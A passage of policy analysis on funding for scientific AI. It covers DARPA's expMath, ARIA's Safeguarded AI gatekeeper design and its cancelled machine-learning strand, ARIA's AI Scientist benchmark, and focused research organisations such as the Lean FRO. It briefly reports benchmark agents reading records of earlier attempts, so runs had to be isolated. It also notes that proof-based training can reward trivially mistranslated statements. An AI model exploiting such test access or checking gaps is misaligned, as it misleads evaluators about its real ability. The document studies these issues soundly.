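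DARPA's Exponentiating Mathematics programme (expMath) has the clearest numerical targets of the eight. Its funding call, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), asks for an AI collaborator that can break a problem into lemmas (smaller results that help to prove a theorem) and prove them. The system must succeed on 90% of the test problems and solve them 100 times as fast as a graduate student working by hand.

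The call suggests a test in which evaluators remove one or more lemmas from a research paper. The system must then propose the missing lemma or an equivalent, translate it into a formal language such as Lean (a proof assistant), prove it, and explain the proof in ordinary language. DARPA plans evaluations every six months and bars any organisation from both building and evaluating the systems. This is an improvement on the speech programme, where some of the builders helped to set the targets.

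The tests will still be hard to design. A large model's training data may include the paper, so evaluators need lemmas from outside that data. Testing the speed target requires experiments with people, which DARPA (2025) told applicants it would like to start within a year. The comparison with a student working by hand is also rather generous to the system by 2026, since many students could use an AI model. A student with an ordinary commercial model would be a more informative baseline.

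DARPA chose 13 university-based teams on 21 March 2026, according to UCLA (2026), whose team received $5m for three years. Brachfeld (2026) reports a $2.6m award to a team from the University of Maryland and MIT. If the average award is halfway between these, the 13 awards would total about $50m. Private investors are also interested in the problem. DARPA's *expMath* lists talks by five companies at the programme's kickoff, including Harmonic, Axiom and Math Inc. The page dates the kickoff to March 2025, but it was probably in March 2026, because proposals weren't due until July 2025.

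One early product is Lea, an open-source system from the team led by New York University (NYU). The team wanted to reduce the work of translating papers into Lean, which can take an expert between a day and several weeks per page, according to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*. According to Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026) in *Lea*, a mathematician can edit a proof, redirect the strategy or reject an action while the AI is working. Their case study used GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

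A mathematician outlined a known argument about the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum (there are five for the number 4). Lea then produced a complete Lean proof, using 38 calls to subordinate AI agents. The mathematician sent 28 messages, mostly to approve definitions or methods that Lea had proposed. One message corrected a serious error, in which an agent had proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of the target.

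That mistake shows a general weakness of machine-checked proofs. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the AI's Lean version leaves out the requirement that the two numbers be prime. The new statement is easy to prove, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it. Lea therefore has an "audited" status, which only a person can assign, after checking that the formal statement means what the author intended.

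Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have one case study and no controlled comparison with other tools. They also don't measure the time saved, so the result can't be compared with DARPA's target. Two mathematics papers from the same project briefly describe how its members use AI. For *Typical Bohnenblust–Hille Ratios* (2026), the mathematicians used ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to test ideas and refine estimates. For *Symmetric Kahane–Salem–Zygmund Inequalities and the Supremum Norm* (2026), they used Lea to check several proofs, then verified its output themselves. Neither paper is evidence that people outside the project have adopted the tools.

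DARPA justified expMath partly by saying that existing AI efforts were aimed at school olympiad problems rather than professional mathematics. General-purpose AI has advanced quickly since then. Nineteen months after the expMath call, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written papers, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The company claims a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and progress related to the Riemann hypothesis, both of which DARPA named when describing its test areas. Mathematicians are still working through the papers, and some of the results could be wrong, but DARPA's description of existing AI efforts is out of date.

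This weakens the case for paying universities to build another system that proves lemmas. It may strengthen the case for the translation and checking tools, because somebody has to work out whether hundreds of AI-written proofs are correct and what they mean. DARPA could redirect the programme toward those tools, but in mid-2026 it still described the goal as an AI co-author that proposes and proves useful abstractions.

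### Cancellations and what remained

Most of these programmes were too old to be cancelled in 2025 or 2026. HACMS, Make-It and DIFFERENTIATE should have finished before then, and SD2 and AMD probably should have too. DARPA went ahead with expMath, though it chose the teams almost three months after the start date it had told applicants to budget for. ARPA-H's programmes look more exposed because the White House has requested budget cuts. A cancellation for that reason would be weak evidence about whether the technology worked.

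DARPA usually seems to redirect work by starting another programme. It moved from Make-It to AMD, and it carried the formal methods from HACMS into later military projects. This lets DARPA support a field for longer than any single programme is planned to last, provided that a manager wants to continue. In the table, "not established" means that a figure or result may or may not exist.

| Programme | Dates | Budget | Written target | Technology | Best-documented result | What remained |
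|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS (DARPA) | From 2012; demonstrations in 2017 | Not established | Provably secure vehicle software | Formal verification | Hackers failed to break into a helicopter in six weeks or in flight (DARPA's account) | Public tools; some military use |
| Make-It (DARPA) | 2016–2021 for MIT's part | Not established | Fully automated chemical synthesiser | Neural networks trained on reactions, with search | 15 molecules made by planner and robot (peer-reviewed) | ASKCOS, still under development in 2024; company consortium |
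| SD2 (DARPA) | Call in 2016 | Not established | Faster discovery and robust design; no number | Models learned from experiments | Not established | Not established |
| AMD (DARPA) | Call in 2018 | Not established | Several years cut to months or weeks | Predictive models linked to automated experiments | Automated rounds of dye discovery (peer-reviewed) | Not established |
| DIFFERENTIATE (ARPA-E) | Awards in 2019, for two years | $15m | To learn whether the tools are worth the cost | Machine learning for engineering design | Not established | Not established |
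| CATALYST (ARPA-H) | From 2024 | Not established | Better prediction of toxicity; number not established | Computational models of drug safety | Not established | Not established |
| MATRIX (ARPA-H) | From 2024, for three years | Over $48m | Ranking of drugs against diseases; number not established | Machine learning on drug and disease data | Not established | Not established |
| expMath (DARPA) | 2026 to about 2029 | Perhaps $50m, from two known awards | 90% of test problems; 100 times as fast as a student | Language models with proof assistants | One Lea case study, with no comparison | Lea, open source; programme still running |

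## ARIA's cancelled strand of specialised AI

DARPA went ahead with expMath even though general-purpose models were improving quickly at the same work. The UK's ARIA faced the same problem in its £59m Safeguarded AI programme, and in late 2025 it cancelled the part that would have built specialised AI, before awarding the main grant. The programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, its programme director (ARIA's term for a programme manager). He wanted to show that AI could help to run an electricity grid or a clinical trial with a mathematical guarantee of safety.

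### How a gatekeeper would work

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, argued that the usual ways of checking general-purpose models can't provide such a guarantee. Testers ask a model a fixed set of questions, or skilled users try to make it do something harmful. Either method can find a problem, but finding none proves little, because the public will try things the testers didn't. Dalrymple wanted an upper limit on the probability of harm that would hold in every situation the system might plausibly face.

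*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he co-wrote, defines the three parts of his design. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof certificate, a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Together they form a "gatekeeper" that keeps an AI system within agreed limits for one application.

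Suppose an AI system controls a generator and a battery for a small town that gets most of its power from the wind. In some hours the wind supplies less than the town uses. If the battery starts an hour with *b* megawatt-hours (MWh), the generator produces *g* and the shortfall is *s*, the battery ends the hour with *b* + *g* − *s*. The town loses power if that number is below zero. The generator can produce up to 10 MWh an hour. According to the world model, the chance of a shortfall above 8 MWh is at most one in ten million in any hour.

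The specification could then require that the chance of the AI system causing a blackout in a year stay below 1 in 1,000. Dalrymple's sample specification counts only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing, so a blackout caused by a storm bringing down power lines wouldn't count against the system.

The certificate could rest on the single rule that the generator runs at full power whenever the battery holds less than 8 MWh. A battery holding at least 8 MWh can cover the worst expected shortfall alone, and when it holds less, the generator's 10 MWh covers the shortfall and adds at least 2 MWh to the battery. Only a shortfall above 8 MWh could black out the town, and the chance of one in the 8,760 hours of a year is at most 0.09%, just inside the 0.1% limit. The certificate would fail Dalrymple's sample specification, which sets a limit of 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%.

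The proof also has to show that the AI follows the rule at every possible battery level, which is hard to do for a large neural network. Dalrymple suggested avoiding this problem by having a program check each action just before the AI takes it. If the battery holds 6 MWh and the AI is about to leave the generator off on the strength of a windy forecast, the check fails because a shortfall of 8 MWh would leave the town 2 MWh short. A simple backup controller that follows the rule then takes over and starts the generator.

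The guarantee depends on the world model being accurate. If a new factory opens and raises the worst shortfall to 12 MWh, the proof will still be valid, but the town will lose power when the battery is down to 1 MWh. Dalrymple therefore wanted people to audit every change to a world model, and software to check for measurements that the model didn't allow.

Clinical trials suit the method less well. A world model might describe how patients respond to each dose, and a specification might limit the chance of a serious side effect. But a trial exists to find out how patients respond, so the model must allow for a wide range of responses, and the wider the range, the harder it is to certify any useful dose. The problem is smaller for decisions such as which hospital should recruit next. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for teams to work on applications, ARIA asked for subjects without unsolved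 scientific problems at their centre, but listed clinical trial optimisation among its examples.

A gatekeeper restricts an AI system's actions but not its knowledge. Dalrymple planned to take copies of a general-purpose model and train each one further. Some copies would help experts write world models, one would search for proofs, and one would become a controller simple enough to verify. The grid controller would therefore have been domain-restricted only in its output.

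### The £18m organisation

ARIA wanted a single organisation to do all the machine learning in its Safeguarded AI programme, whose scientific director was Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. In April 2025, the call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered a total of £1m to up to five teams, which would write full plans over three and a half months. In June, a second *Safeguarded AI* call (2025), open to anyone, offered one grant of £18m, about 30% of the programme's budget.

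The winner would have had four jobs:

- helping experts to turn their knowledge into world models
- drawing correct conclusions from those models
- checking whether a proposed action was safe
- training controllers, including the backup ones

ARIA required the host to be a UK nonprofit, though companies and universities could set up a separate one to apply. ARIA was worried about misuse, because a method for building AI that reliably meets any specification would also work for a harmful one. Applicants had to plan for strong cybersecurity and a board whose only duty was to society at large. They also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6m from other funders.

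The new organisation would have resembled an FRO, but had only about two years, from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, instead of about five. In that time it would have had to hire researchers in a very competitive market, secure its computers and do the research.

It was also fragile, as Strategic Computing had been, because it depended on other teams. Theorists were to hand over the language for writing world models in September 2026, and software teams were to finish the tools for it in August or September 2027. Application teams had to deliver working products or pilots by the end of 2027. The new organisation could have used prototypes earlier but would have had the finished tools for only three or four months.

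ARIA foresaw competition from general-purpose models. It told applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did each job, and to predict how their own work and general progress in AI would change those measurements over two years. It had also warned in April that it might "fund zero teams".

### The cancellation

Applications closed on 1 October 2025, and ARIA had promised a decision by mid-November, but it made no award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, had improved faster than he expected when he designed the programme. He now thought that many of the abilities the £18m would have paid for were likely to arrive soon anyway.

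As the deadline approached, Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would probably reject every application. One of them, Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked why they didn't just stop. Dalrymple said this hadn't occurred to him but quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, when they called him.

Dalrymple's evidence was that each of the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations. Tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, also supported his view. These tests mostly concern software, so they are reasonable evidence about some of the cancelled work, such as turning an engineer's description of a grid into a formal model, which is a lot like programming. The Lea case study also suggests that a general-purpose model can now write long machine-checked proofs with some human guidance. METR's tests are weaker evidence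 about training a neural network to run a grid in a way that a program can prove safe. Dalrymple claimed only that "many" of the abilities would arrive by default, and he didn't say which ones might not.

The strength of his case depends on how likely he thought it was that general-purpose models would make the new organisation's work redundant. Suppose the organisation had a 20% chance of building what it promised. With a 50% chance of redundancy, ARIA would have spent an average of £180m for each result that anyone needed. The average rises to £450m at 80% and £900m at 90%. He gave no probability in the interview, so outsiders can't check his judgment this way.

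### From grids to firewalls

Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before its launch, succeeded Dalrymple in 2026, and he became its technical advisor. In May she published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which confirmed that the £18m had gone to the mathematical tools. ARIA was already paying for these tools. It had funded 22 theory projects, according to its list of *Safeguarded AI* teams. It also planned to spend £14.2m on software and user interfaces, with a go/no-go decision after the first 12 months, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*.

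The tools are now meant mainly for AI agents. One planned feature is a database that accepts a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof, so that thousands of agents can build on each other's work without having to trust each other. People would focus on auditing the specifications.

Ammann expects that ordinary proofs will often be out of reach for neural networks that control physical equipment, so she proposes training a second network as a certificate. The classic certificate is a quantity that falls with every step the system takes, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl, which shows that the system will settle down. Such a quantity is hard to find but much easier to check. Training these certificates is itself machine learning, so part of the cancelled work appears to have continued in the tools.

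Ammann also gave a reason that Dalrymple had not mentioned in the interview. The original thesis had the very ambitious aim of getting countries and companies to agree to use superhuman AI only inside gatekeepers. In Dalrymple's simplified model, such an agreement could become stable if gatekeepers could reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. Ammann thinks a timely agreement has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

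Dalrymple's reason was faster progress in general-purpose models, which makes a gatekeeper cheaper to build. Ammann's was fading hopes of an agreement, which reduce the number of people who would ever have to use one. Slower AI progress would have weakened Dalrymple's reason but not Ammann's.

The change also affected the work on grids and clinical trials. In its 2024 call, ARIA had planned to spend £5.4m on about ten pilot projects and roughly £8m on a second phase, in which two to four teams would build real products. On its *Safeguarded AI* programme page from mid-2026, ARIA announced that it had dropped the second phase and would concentrate on cybersecurity. It explained that it had assumed dangerous AI might not become openly available, and that this had turned out to be wrong. The pilots continued to their planned end, and ARIA considered extending a few. In one pilot, the start-up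 HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the supply process.

Cybersecurity is a surprising replacement because the 2024 call excluded it. ARIA reasoned that the AI community already considered verified software possible and valuable, so the programme would add little. Ammann argues that proving software correct has been too laborious for large systems, that AI could change this, and that AI is also making cyberattacks more dangerous. HACMS showed that the approach can work on a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who managed HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

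| Strand | Plan in 2024–25 | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical tools | Theory projects, plus £14.2m for software and interfaces | Enlarged with the £18m |
| Machine learning | £18m for one new nonprofit | Cancelled |
| Applications | £5.4m for pilots, then about £8m for products in areas such as grids and clinical trials | Second phase cancelled; cybersecurity first |

ARIA's first cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026. ARIA sought teams to build verified software and others to attack it, and has promised to announce the winners in the coming months. On 4 September it opened another call, for teams that build security-critical components, according to its latest *Safeguarded AI* page. The first application deadline is 31 October, and applicants should hear by 30 November. Funded teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each finished system.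 The programme ends at the end of 2027, so a team that started in December 2026 would have time for about seven cycles.

Under the old timetable, the software teams were to hand over maintenance of their code to the £18m organisation in autumn 2027. That organisation has been cancelled, and although ARIA has put more money into the software, nobody has yet agreed to maintain it. In May 2026, Ammann still listed maintenance, documentation and governance of the open-source tools among the programme's unanswered questions.

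### The AI Scientist call

While ARIA was closing the machine-learning strand, it was also funding a much broader kind of scientific AI, which it called "AI Scientists". These systems are meant to propose hypotheses, plan and run experiments, interpret the results and try again. *Why we're exploring AI Scientists* (Rowstron, 2025) described a plan to fund five or six organisations that already had such systems. According to ARIA's *AI Scientists*, the call received 245 applications, more than any earlier ARIA call. ARIA raised the budget from £3m to £6m and chose 12 projects, each lasting nine months.

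The average award is £500,000, and about one application in twenty succeeded. Half the teams are British and the rest come from the United States and elsewhere in Europe, according to Infobae's *El Reino Unido liderará la automatización de experimentos científicos con 12 proyectos* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Lila Sciences, an American company, is working on quantum dots, tiny semiconductor particles used in displays and medical technology. A robot chemist at the University of Liverpool uses a vision-language model to notice and correct its mistakes. ThetaWorld, a system from a London start-up, uses large language models to design experiments on batteries.

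Each team has two problems, one it expects to solve and one it expects to struggle with. This partly avoids the difficulty with early milestones, because a team that fails at the harder problem has still done what ARIA asked. However, teams have an incentive to choose carefully, since they proposed the problems themselves and could pick an easy one they had nearly solved.

ARIA funded the nine-month projects partly to find out what current systems can do before it commits more money. Rowstron told MIT Technology Review that they would provide a baseline for larger calls. Because the projects are short, their models won't be badly out of date by the end. The £18m organisation, by contrast, would have made its technical plan in 2025 and delivered in late 2027.

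It is unclear whether any of the 12 systems has discovered anything. ARIA announced the projects in January 2026, so they should finish around October or November if they started promptly. ARIA's *AI in Science* links to press coverage of the Oxford team's cancer vaccine work and to ARIA's own benchmark, but not to results from the projects.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes that benchmark, which tests general-purpose models in simulated laboratories. Rowstron and Chadha built a system called Albert, in which a model switches between the roles of proposing theories, choosing which to test, and running the experiment. Albert had up to 24 hours in each of five invented worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had about five hidden rules that don't hold on Earth, so Albert couldn't succeed by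 recalling textbook knowledge.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Scores had risen a lot over the previous six months, which fits Dalrymple's view of how fast these models improve.

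The scoring was generous, because each model kept the best of its three attempts at each world and false rules carried no penalty. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge this, and that none of the work took place in a real laboratory. They also found that the agents read the records of earlier attempts when they could, so they had to isolate each run. A funder that judges AI systems by milestones would need to take the same precaution.

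In a second test, the models had to find the best mixture of 40 compounds, and each experiment after the first 15 lowered the score. Letting the models write their own analysis software helped less than one might expect. With that option, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments, while GPT-5.4 used about 35. A chemist who pays for each experiment might well prefer GPT-5.4's slightly worse materials.

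Infobae also mentions an Indian study in which large language models failed at complex scientific tasks three times out of four. The study predates the newest models in ARIA's benchmark, and a 2025 failure rate is a poor guide to performance in late 2026. The result still supports ARIA's decision to spend £6m on finding out what models can do before spending more.

### Criticism of ARIA

In 2021, before ARIA was set up, Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, called it "a brand in search of a product". The committee wanted the government to give the agency a clearer purpose. Safeguarded AI gives his complaint some support, since within about two years the programme's focus moved from grids and an international safety regime to firewalls. But an agency with a narrow purpose written into law would have found it harder to respond when the technology changed.

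Parliament also left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act, over the objections of opposition MPs and transparency campaigners. Ministers argued that requests would burden a small agency, while the objectors pointed out that DARPA is subject to the equivalent American law. The exemption matters for the cancellation because, when ARIA interviewed its own programme director about it, he didn't mention how many teams had applied, how good the proposals were or what the reviewers thought. Those details would help outsiders judge whether ARIA gave up a promising project or a weak set of applications.

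### Did the form work?

Supporters of the ARPA form can point to how little the cancellation cost. ARIA had set aside at most £1m to prepare the strand, and it kept £18m that it could spend elsewhere. The decision took a conversation and a phone call. In the staged example, a funder gains most from a gate by checking whether anyone still needs the tool, as ARIA did. If ARIA had waited a year, it would have had to close an organisation with staff, computers and other donors.

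The cancellation is weaker evidence for go/no-go decisions than it appears, because no project had started. Any funder can decline to make a grant, and a research council can reject every application to a call. ARIA's advantage was that the person who decided not to spend the money could move it to another part of the same programme without waiting for a new budget or call. Some of the burden fell on the teams that had spent months on proposals of up to 50 pages and had found donors willing to promise £3.6m.

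A sceptic could say that ARIA failed to sustain specialised AI long enough to give it a chance. The programme launched in 2024 but funded theory before applications, so the machine learning could not begin until 2026, when less than two years remained. With so little time left, work that might pay off in 2030 looks redundant even if grid operators will still want it. A national laboratory could have started small in 2024 and continued past 2027.

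It would still have faced the same general-purpose models, and a longer commitment might only have made the mistake more expensive. The late start seems a better explanation than the time limit. If ARIA had funded a small machine-learning team in 2024, it would at least have had its own measurements to compare with Dalrymple's expectations.

The strand is also a poor test of narrow AI, because the specialised systems would have been modified copies of general-purpose models. Further training would have given them extra skill, but each new frontier model was likely to erode that advantage. A crystal predictor trained on unpublished failed syntheses can keep its advantage as general-purpose models improve, because their developers don't have the data. ARIA's experience is therefore a strong warning against spending two years improving somebody else's model, but a weaker one against building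 a dataset.

Dalrymple's view should become testable in 2027, when the tools are finished. Someone could give them to an ordinary frontier model and ask for a certified controller for a realistic grid. ARIA has dropped the second phase of applications, which makes it less likely that anyone in the programme will try this, though Ammann is considering another applications call in 2027.

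## What focused research organisations report having built

ARIA decided not to fund its £18m organisation, but about a dozen focused research organisations (FROs) exist. Convergent Research launched nearly all of them, and several have been running for years. Most accounts of their results come from people who founded, funded or worked for them, so claims that outsiders can check deserve the most weight.

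### How the form began

The idea for focused research organisations came out of brain mapping. Adam Marblestone, Sam Rodriques and Andrew Payne all worked in the lab of MIT neuroscientist Ed Boyden. According to MIT (2025), trying to start large brain-mapping projects convinced them that nobody funded medium-sized engineering teams to build scientific infrastructure. In the last chapter of his 2019 PhD thesis, Rodriques argued for a nonprofit organisation dedicated to science and structured like a company.

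In 2020 Marblestone interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields during a fellowship at the Federation of American Scientists, and concluded that those fields had the same gap. The essay he wrote with Rodriques attracted donors, and in 2021 he and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent with Tom Kalil, a former US science policy official. The first two FROs started that year. One of them, E11 Bio, maps brains and is led by Payne, one of the people who had wanted this kind of organisation.

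Convergent's original size range for an FRO was 10 to 30 staff and $20m to $50m over three to seven years. The midpoints (20 people, $35m and five years) work out to $350,000 per person per year. That has to cover equipment and materials as well as salaries, but it's far more than a university laboratory spends on a doctoral student.

A project must also produce something that other researchers can use and that no existing institution would build. To find such projects, Marblestone and Gamick use the "tech tree" from strategy games, in which basic capabilities make up the trunk and the inventions that depend on them are branches. They prefer to fill gaps near the trunk. By that reasoning, a large record of failed crystal syntheses is a better project for an FRO than a predictor for one class of battery materials, because researchers could train many predictors on the record.

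Scientists rarely outline such projects unprompted because they are busy with experiments and papers. Convergent therefore asks them for ideas through workshops, commissioned papers and open calls. Its call with ARIA drew nearly 100 applications, from which it chose five founding teams for a six-month residency.

### How Lean checks a proof

The Lean FRO, which develops the Lean proof assistant, is the FRO most closely connected to AI. Lean's central component is its kernel, a fairly small program that checks every step of a finished proof, so the rest of Lean, including the commands that help people write proofs, can be large and unreliable without letting a false proof pass.

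A short example shows what the kernel does. Lean defines addition on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) by two rules:

1. a + 0 = a
2. a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1

The statement n + 0 = n is true by the first rule. The statement 0 + n = n looks just as obvious, but neither rule applies to it directly, because both depend on whether the number on the right is zero. It needs a proof, and this one is enough:

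```
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
  | 0     => rfl
  | n + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_plus n)
```

The first line states the theorem for every natural number. The second handles zero, using `rfl`, which works when both sides compute to the same result. The third handles every other number, which must be one more than some smaller number n. It adds one to both sides of the theorem for n, 0 + n = n.

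Lean then checks the two cases:

1. For zero, the kernel applies the first rule to 0 + 0 and gets 0. The two sides match.
2. For n + 1, the claim is that 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1. The kernel applies the second rule and turns the left side into (0 + n) + 1. The proof has already supplied (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1, so the kernel accepts it.

Lean allows the theorem to refer to itself in the third line only because the reference is to a smaller number. This lets Lean rewrite the two cases as an ordinary proof by induction, so the proof isn't circular. Lean would have rejected the third line if it had used the theorem for n + 1 to prove the same case. It would also reject a proof consisting only of `rfl`, even though the theorem is true, so a rejection means that the proof doesn't work, not that the claim is false.

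The guarantee has limits besides the risk of a mistranslated statement. A user can add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and a false axiom makes it possible to prove anything. A user can also write `sorry` in place of a missing step, and Lean will continue with a warning. Anyone who relies on a Lean proof should check its axioms, which Lean can list. The kernel could also contain a bug, though its small size makes bugs easier to find, and other people have written separate checkers.

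### What the Lean FRO added

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013, a decade before Lean FRO launched, and volunteers built Lean's main library of mathematics. MIT's article misleadingly credits the FRO with releasing the language. Lean FRO's *Mission* (2023), published at the launch on 25 July 2023, describes the narrower job of making Lean easier to use, better able to handle large projects and better at finding routine steps by itself. Breitner, an engineer at the organisation, names de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich as its founders.

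Faster checking matters because the volunteers' library of formal mathematics has more than a million lines, and a change to a basic definition can force Lean to recheck everything that depends on it. If that takes hours, people will avoid fixing bad definitions. Good automation finds steps that a mathematician doesn't want to write out, such as why 3(x + 2) equals 3x + 6.

In its first year, the Lean FRO worked on the core system, automation, documentation and a standard library, and launched Reservoir, a place where users can find and share Lean packages. It also hired a permanent team. By the autumn of 2026 its work had moved towards the tools around Lean. The Lean FRO plans to make three existing prototypes reliable enough for everyday work:

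- Workbench, which runs Lean in a web browser with nothing to install and is in testing with outside users
- Verso, which turns one source file into both a PDF and an interactive web page
- Verso Blueprints, which show how the parts of a large proof depend on each other

This is good evidence for the teamwork argument for FROs. Few universities would award a doctorate for a package repository, and few companies would pay for one when mathematicians expect to use it for free. The evidence that the work went well is weaker. The FRO said it was pleased with its first-year progress, but it was assessing itself against its own plan.

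The Lean FRO has also replaced its yearly roadmaps with a six-month one, for September 2026 to February 2027, because the field is "changing too quickly to commit to a plan a year ahead". General-purpose models have changed its plans too, but whereas ARIA feared they would make its specialised AI redundant, better models seem to increase the demand for a checker because they can produce many more proofs that need checking.

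The Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the philanthropist Richard Merkin funded the Lean FRO at its launch. Its mission was to last five years, until around July 2028, by which time Lean is meant to be self-sustaining. That will be difficult, because a proof assistant always needs upkeep. AI companies that depend on Lean could easily afford to maintain it, but each would benefit just as much if another company paid. A foundation with members from several companies would be one solution. The FRO could also find a university or government to support a permanent team.

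### How AI systems use Lean

Lean checks a finished proof, so a mathematician doesn't have to trust the model that wrote it. It also lets AI developers train a model without people marking its answers.

Suppose a company has 1,000 mathematical statements written in Lean and a model that attempts to prove each one 50 times. Lean checks the 50,000 attempts and accepts 1,500 of them, which prove 200 different statements. The company trains the model further on the accepted proofs and repeats the process. The improved model should prove some statements that the old one could not. Checking one round by hand, at ten minutes per attempt, would take more than 8,000 hours.

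The method can also reward mistakes. If 20 of the 1,000 statements are wrong translations that are trivial to prove, the model will prove all 20, and they will make up 10% of the 200 successes despite being only 2% of the statements. Some of the model's apparent improvement may therefore come from getting better at finding bad translations. People still have to check the statements, which is slow, skilled work.

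Marblestone and Gamick credit the Lean FRO with helping Google DeepMind's AI programs reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and with enabling Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, to perform at gold-medal level in 2025. Convergent Research lists Harmonic among its funders, along with the OpenAI Foundation and the cloud computing company AWS. Harmonic's use of the FRO's work therefore falls slightly short of the best outside evidence any FRO could have, which is use by companies with no stake in its reputation.

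It is hard to tell how much the Lean FRO's own work contributed. DeepMind's result came only a year after the FRO started, and part of it came from a separate geometry program that doesn't use Lean. OpenAI had also trained a theorem prover on Lean in 2022, before the FRO existed. AI developers would probably have used Lean anyway, although perhaps a slower version with worse documentation. One way to assess the FRO's contribution would be to ask developers which of its changes they rely on and how long the same proofs take to check in the 2023 version of Lean.

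### Four FROs in biology

E11 Bio aims to make mapping the brain's wiring 100 times cheaper. The main cost is tracing neurons. They are long, thin and tightly packed, so software that follows one through a stack of microscope images often loses it, and people then have to correct the errors by hand.

E11's method, PRISM, makes cells easier to tell apart. It swells the tissue so that an ordinary microscope can show finer detail, and gives each neuron a random combination of marker proteins, which shows up as a combination of colours. A machine-learning program then puts the pieces of each neuron together. Ten proteins that each neuron either has or lacks would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. If the software lost track of a neuron and found 20 possible continuations, one of them correct, the chance that any of the 19 wrong ones had the same combination would be about 2%.

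According to MIT, E11 has used PRISM to map part of a mouse's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. This shows that the method works on real tissue, but showing that mapping has become 100 times cheaper would require comparing the full cost per neuron, including the hours people spend on corrections. It is not established whether an outside laboratory has made that comparison.

EvE Bio tests approved drugs against human receptors, the proteins through which many drugs act. It aims to produce a first open map of what each drug does beyond its prescribed use. Marblestone and Gamick report that it has released the largest public dataset of this kind for small-molecule drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Outsiders could verify the size by counting, but it matters more whether another laboratory would get the same readings. A laboratory could check this in a few weeks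 by retesting 200 randomly chosen drug-receptor pairs.

EvE's dataset is the closest real equivalent to the record of failed syntheses. If the team tests every drug on every receptor, the data will include all the pairs that don't interact, which a program that predicts side effects needs as much as the pairs that do.

The Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) works on proteomics, the measurement of large numbers of proteins at once. It wants to make single-cell measurements 100 times cheaper and more accurate. The mass spectrometers normally used are expensive, so PTI labels samples so they can be told apart and runs many of them together. It reports that it can now analyse more than 27 times as many samples in parallel, with better quality.

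Running 27 samples at once is a gain in throughput, but PTI's target is to make each sample 100 times cheaper. If the machine accounts for 80% of the cost of a sample and preparation for 20%, running 27 at once cuts the machine's share to about 3% of the original cost. Each sample then costs 23% of what it did, which is only about four times cheaper. Even if preparation cost nothing, each sample would be only about 34 times cheaper, so to reach 100 times PTI would have to run many more samples at once and make preparation much cheaper. PTI works with academics and contract research companies that would be well placed to confirm its figures, but it is not established that they have.

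Cultivarium wants scientists to be able to grow and engineer any microbe. Most microbes don't grow in a laboratory because nobody knows what conditions they need. Cultivarium has released software that predicts suitable growth conditions from a microbe's genome. It has also released a tool that records how researchers carry out procedures, since small differences in technique can decide whether an experiment works.

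Of the tools the FROs built, the growth software most resembles the crystal predictor, because it takes in technical data and produces a testable prediction. A microbiologist could try it on 50 species and compare its suggestions with those of an experienced colleague. Neither MIT nor Marblestone and Gamick report its accuracy.

Marblestone and Gamick list nine FROs in all. The table classifies them by what they mainly make.

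| FRO | Target | Reported result | Main product | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean FRO | Tools for machine-checked mathematics | Use in medal-level AI systems; Fields Medallists among users | Checker | Wide outside use, though Lean existed before |
| E11 Bio | Brain wiring maps, 100 times cheaper | Map of part of a mouse hippocampus | Imaging method with machine learning | Not established |
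| EvE Bio | Open map of drugs' effects | Largest public dataset of its kind | Data | Not established |
| Parallel Squared | Single-cell protein measurement, 100 times cheaper | Over 27 times as many samples in parallel | Measurement method | Not established |
| Cultivarium | Any microbe grown and engineered | Software that predicts growth conditions | Predictive model | Not established |
| [C]Worthy | Measurement of carbon captured by the ocean | Software and atlases released | Simulation and data | Not established |
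| Forest Neurotech | Ultrasound imaging and stimulation of the brain | First human brain imaging of its type with ultrasound on a chip | Instrument | Not established |
| IMPRINT | History of disease read from immune cells | Model of how B cells (a type of immune cell) develop | Statistical model and methods | Not established |
| Dragonfly | First map of faint ordinary matter and dark matter | A working prototype telescope | Instrument | Not established |

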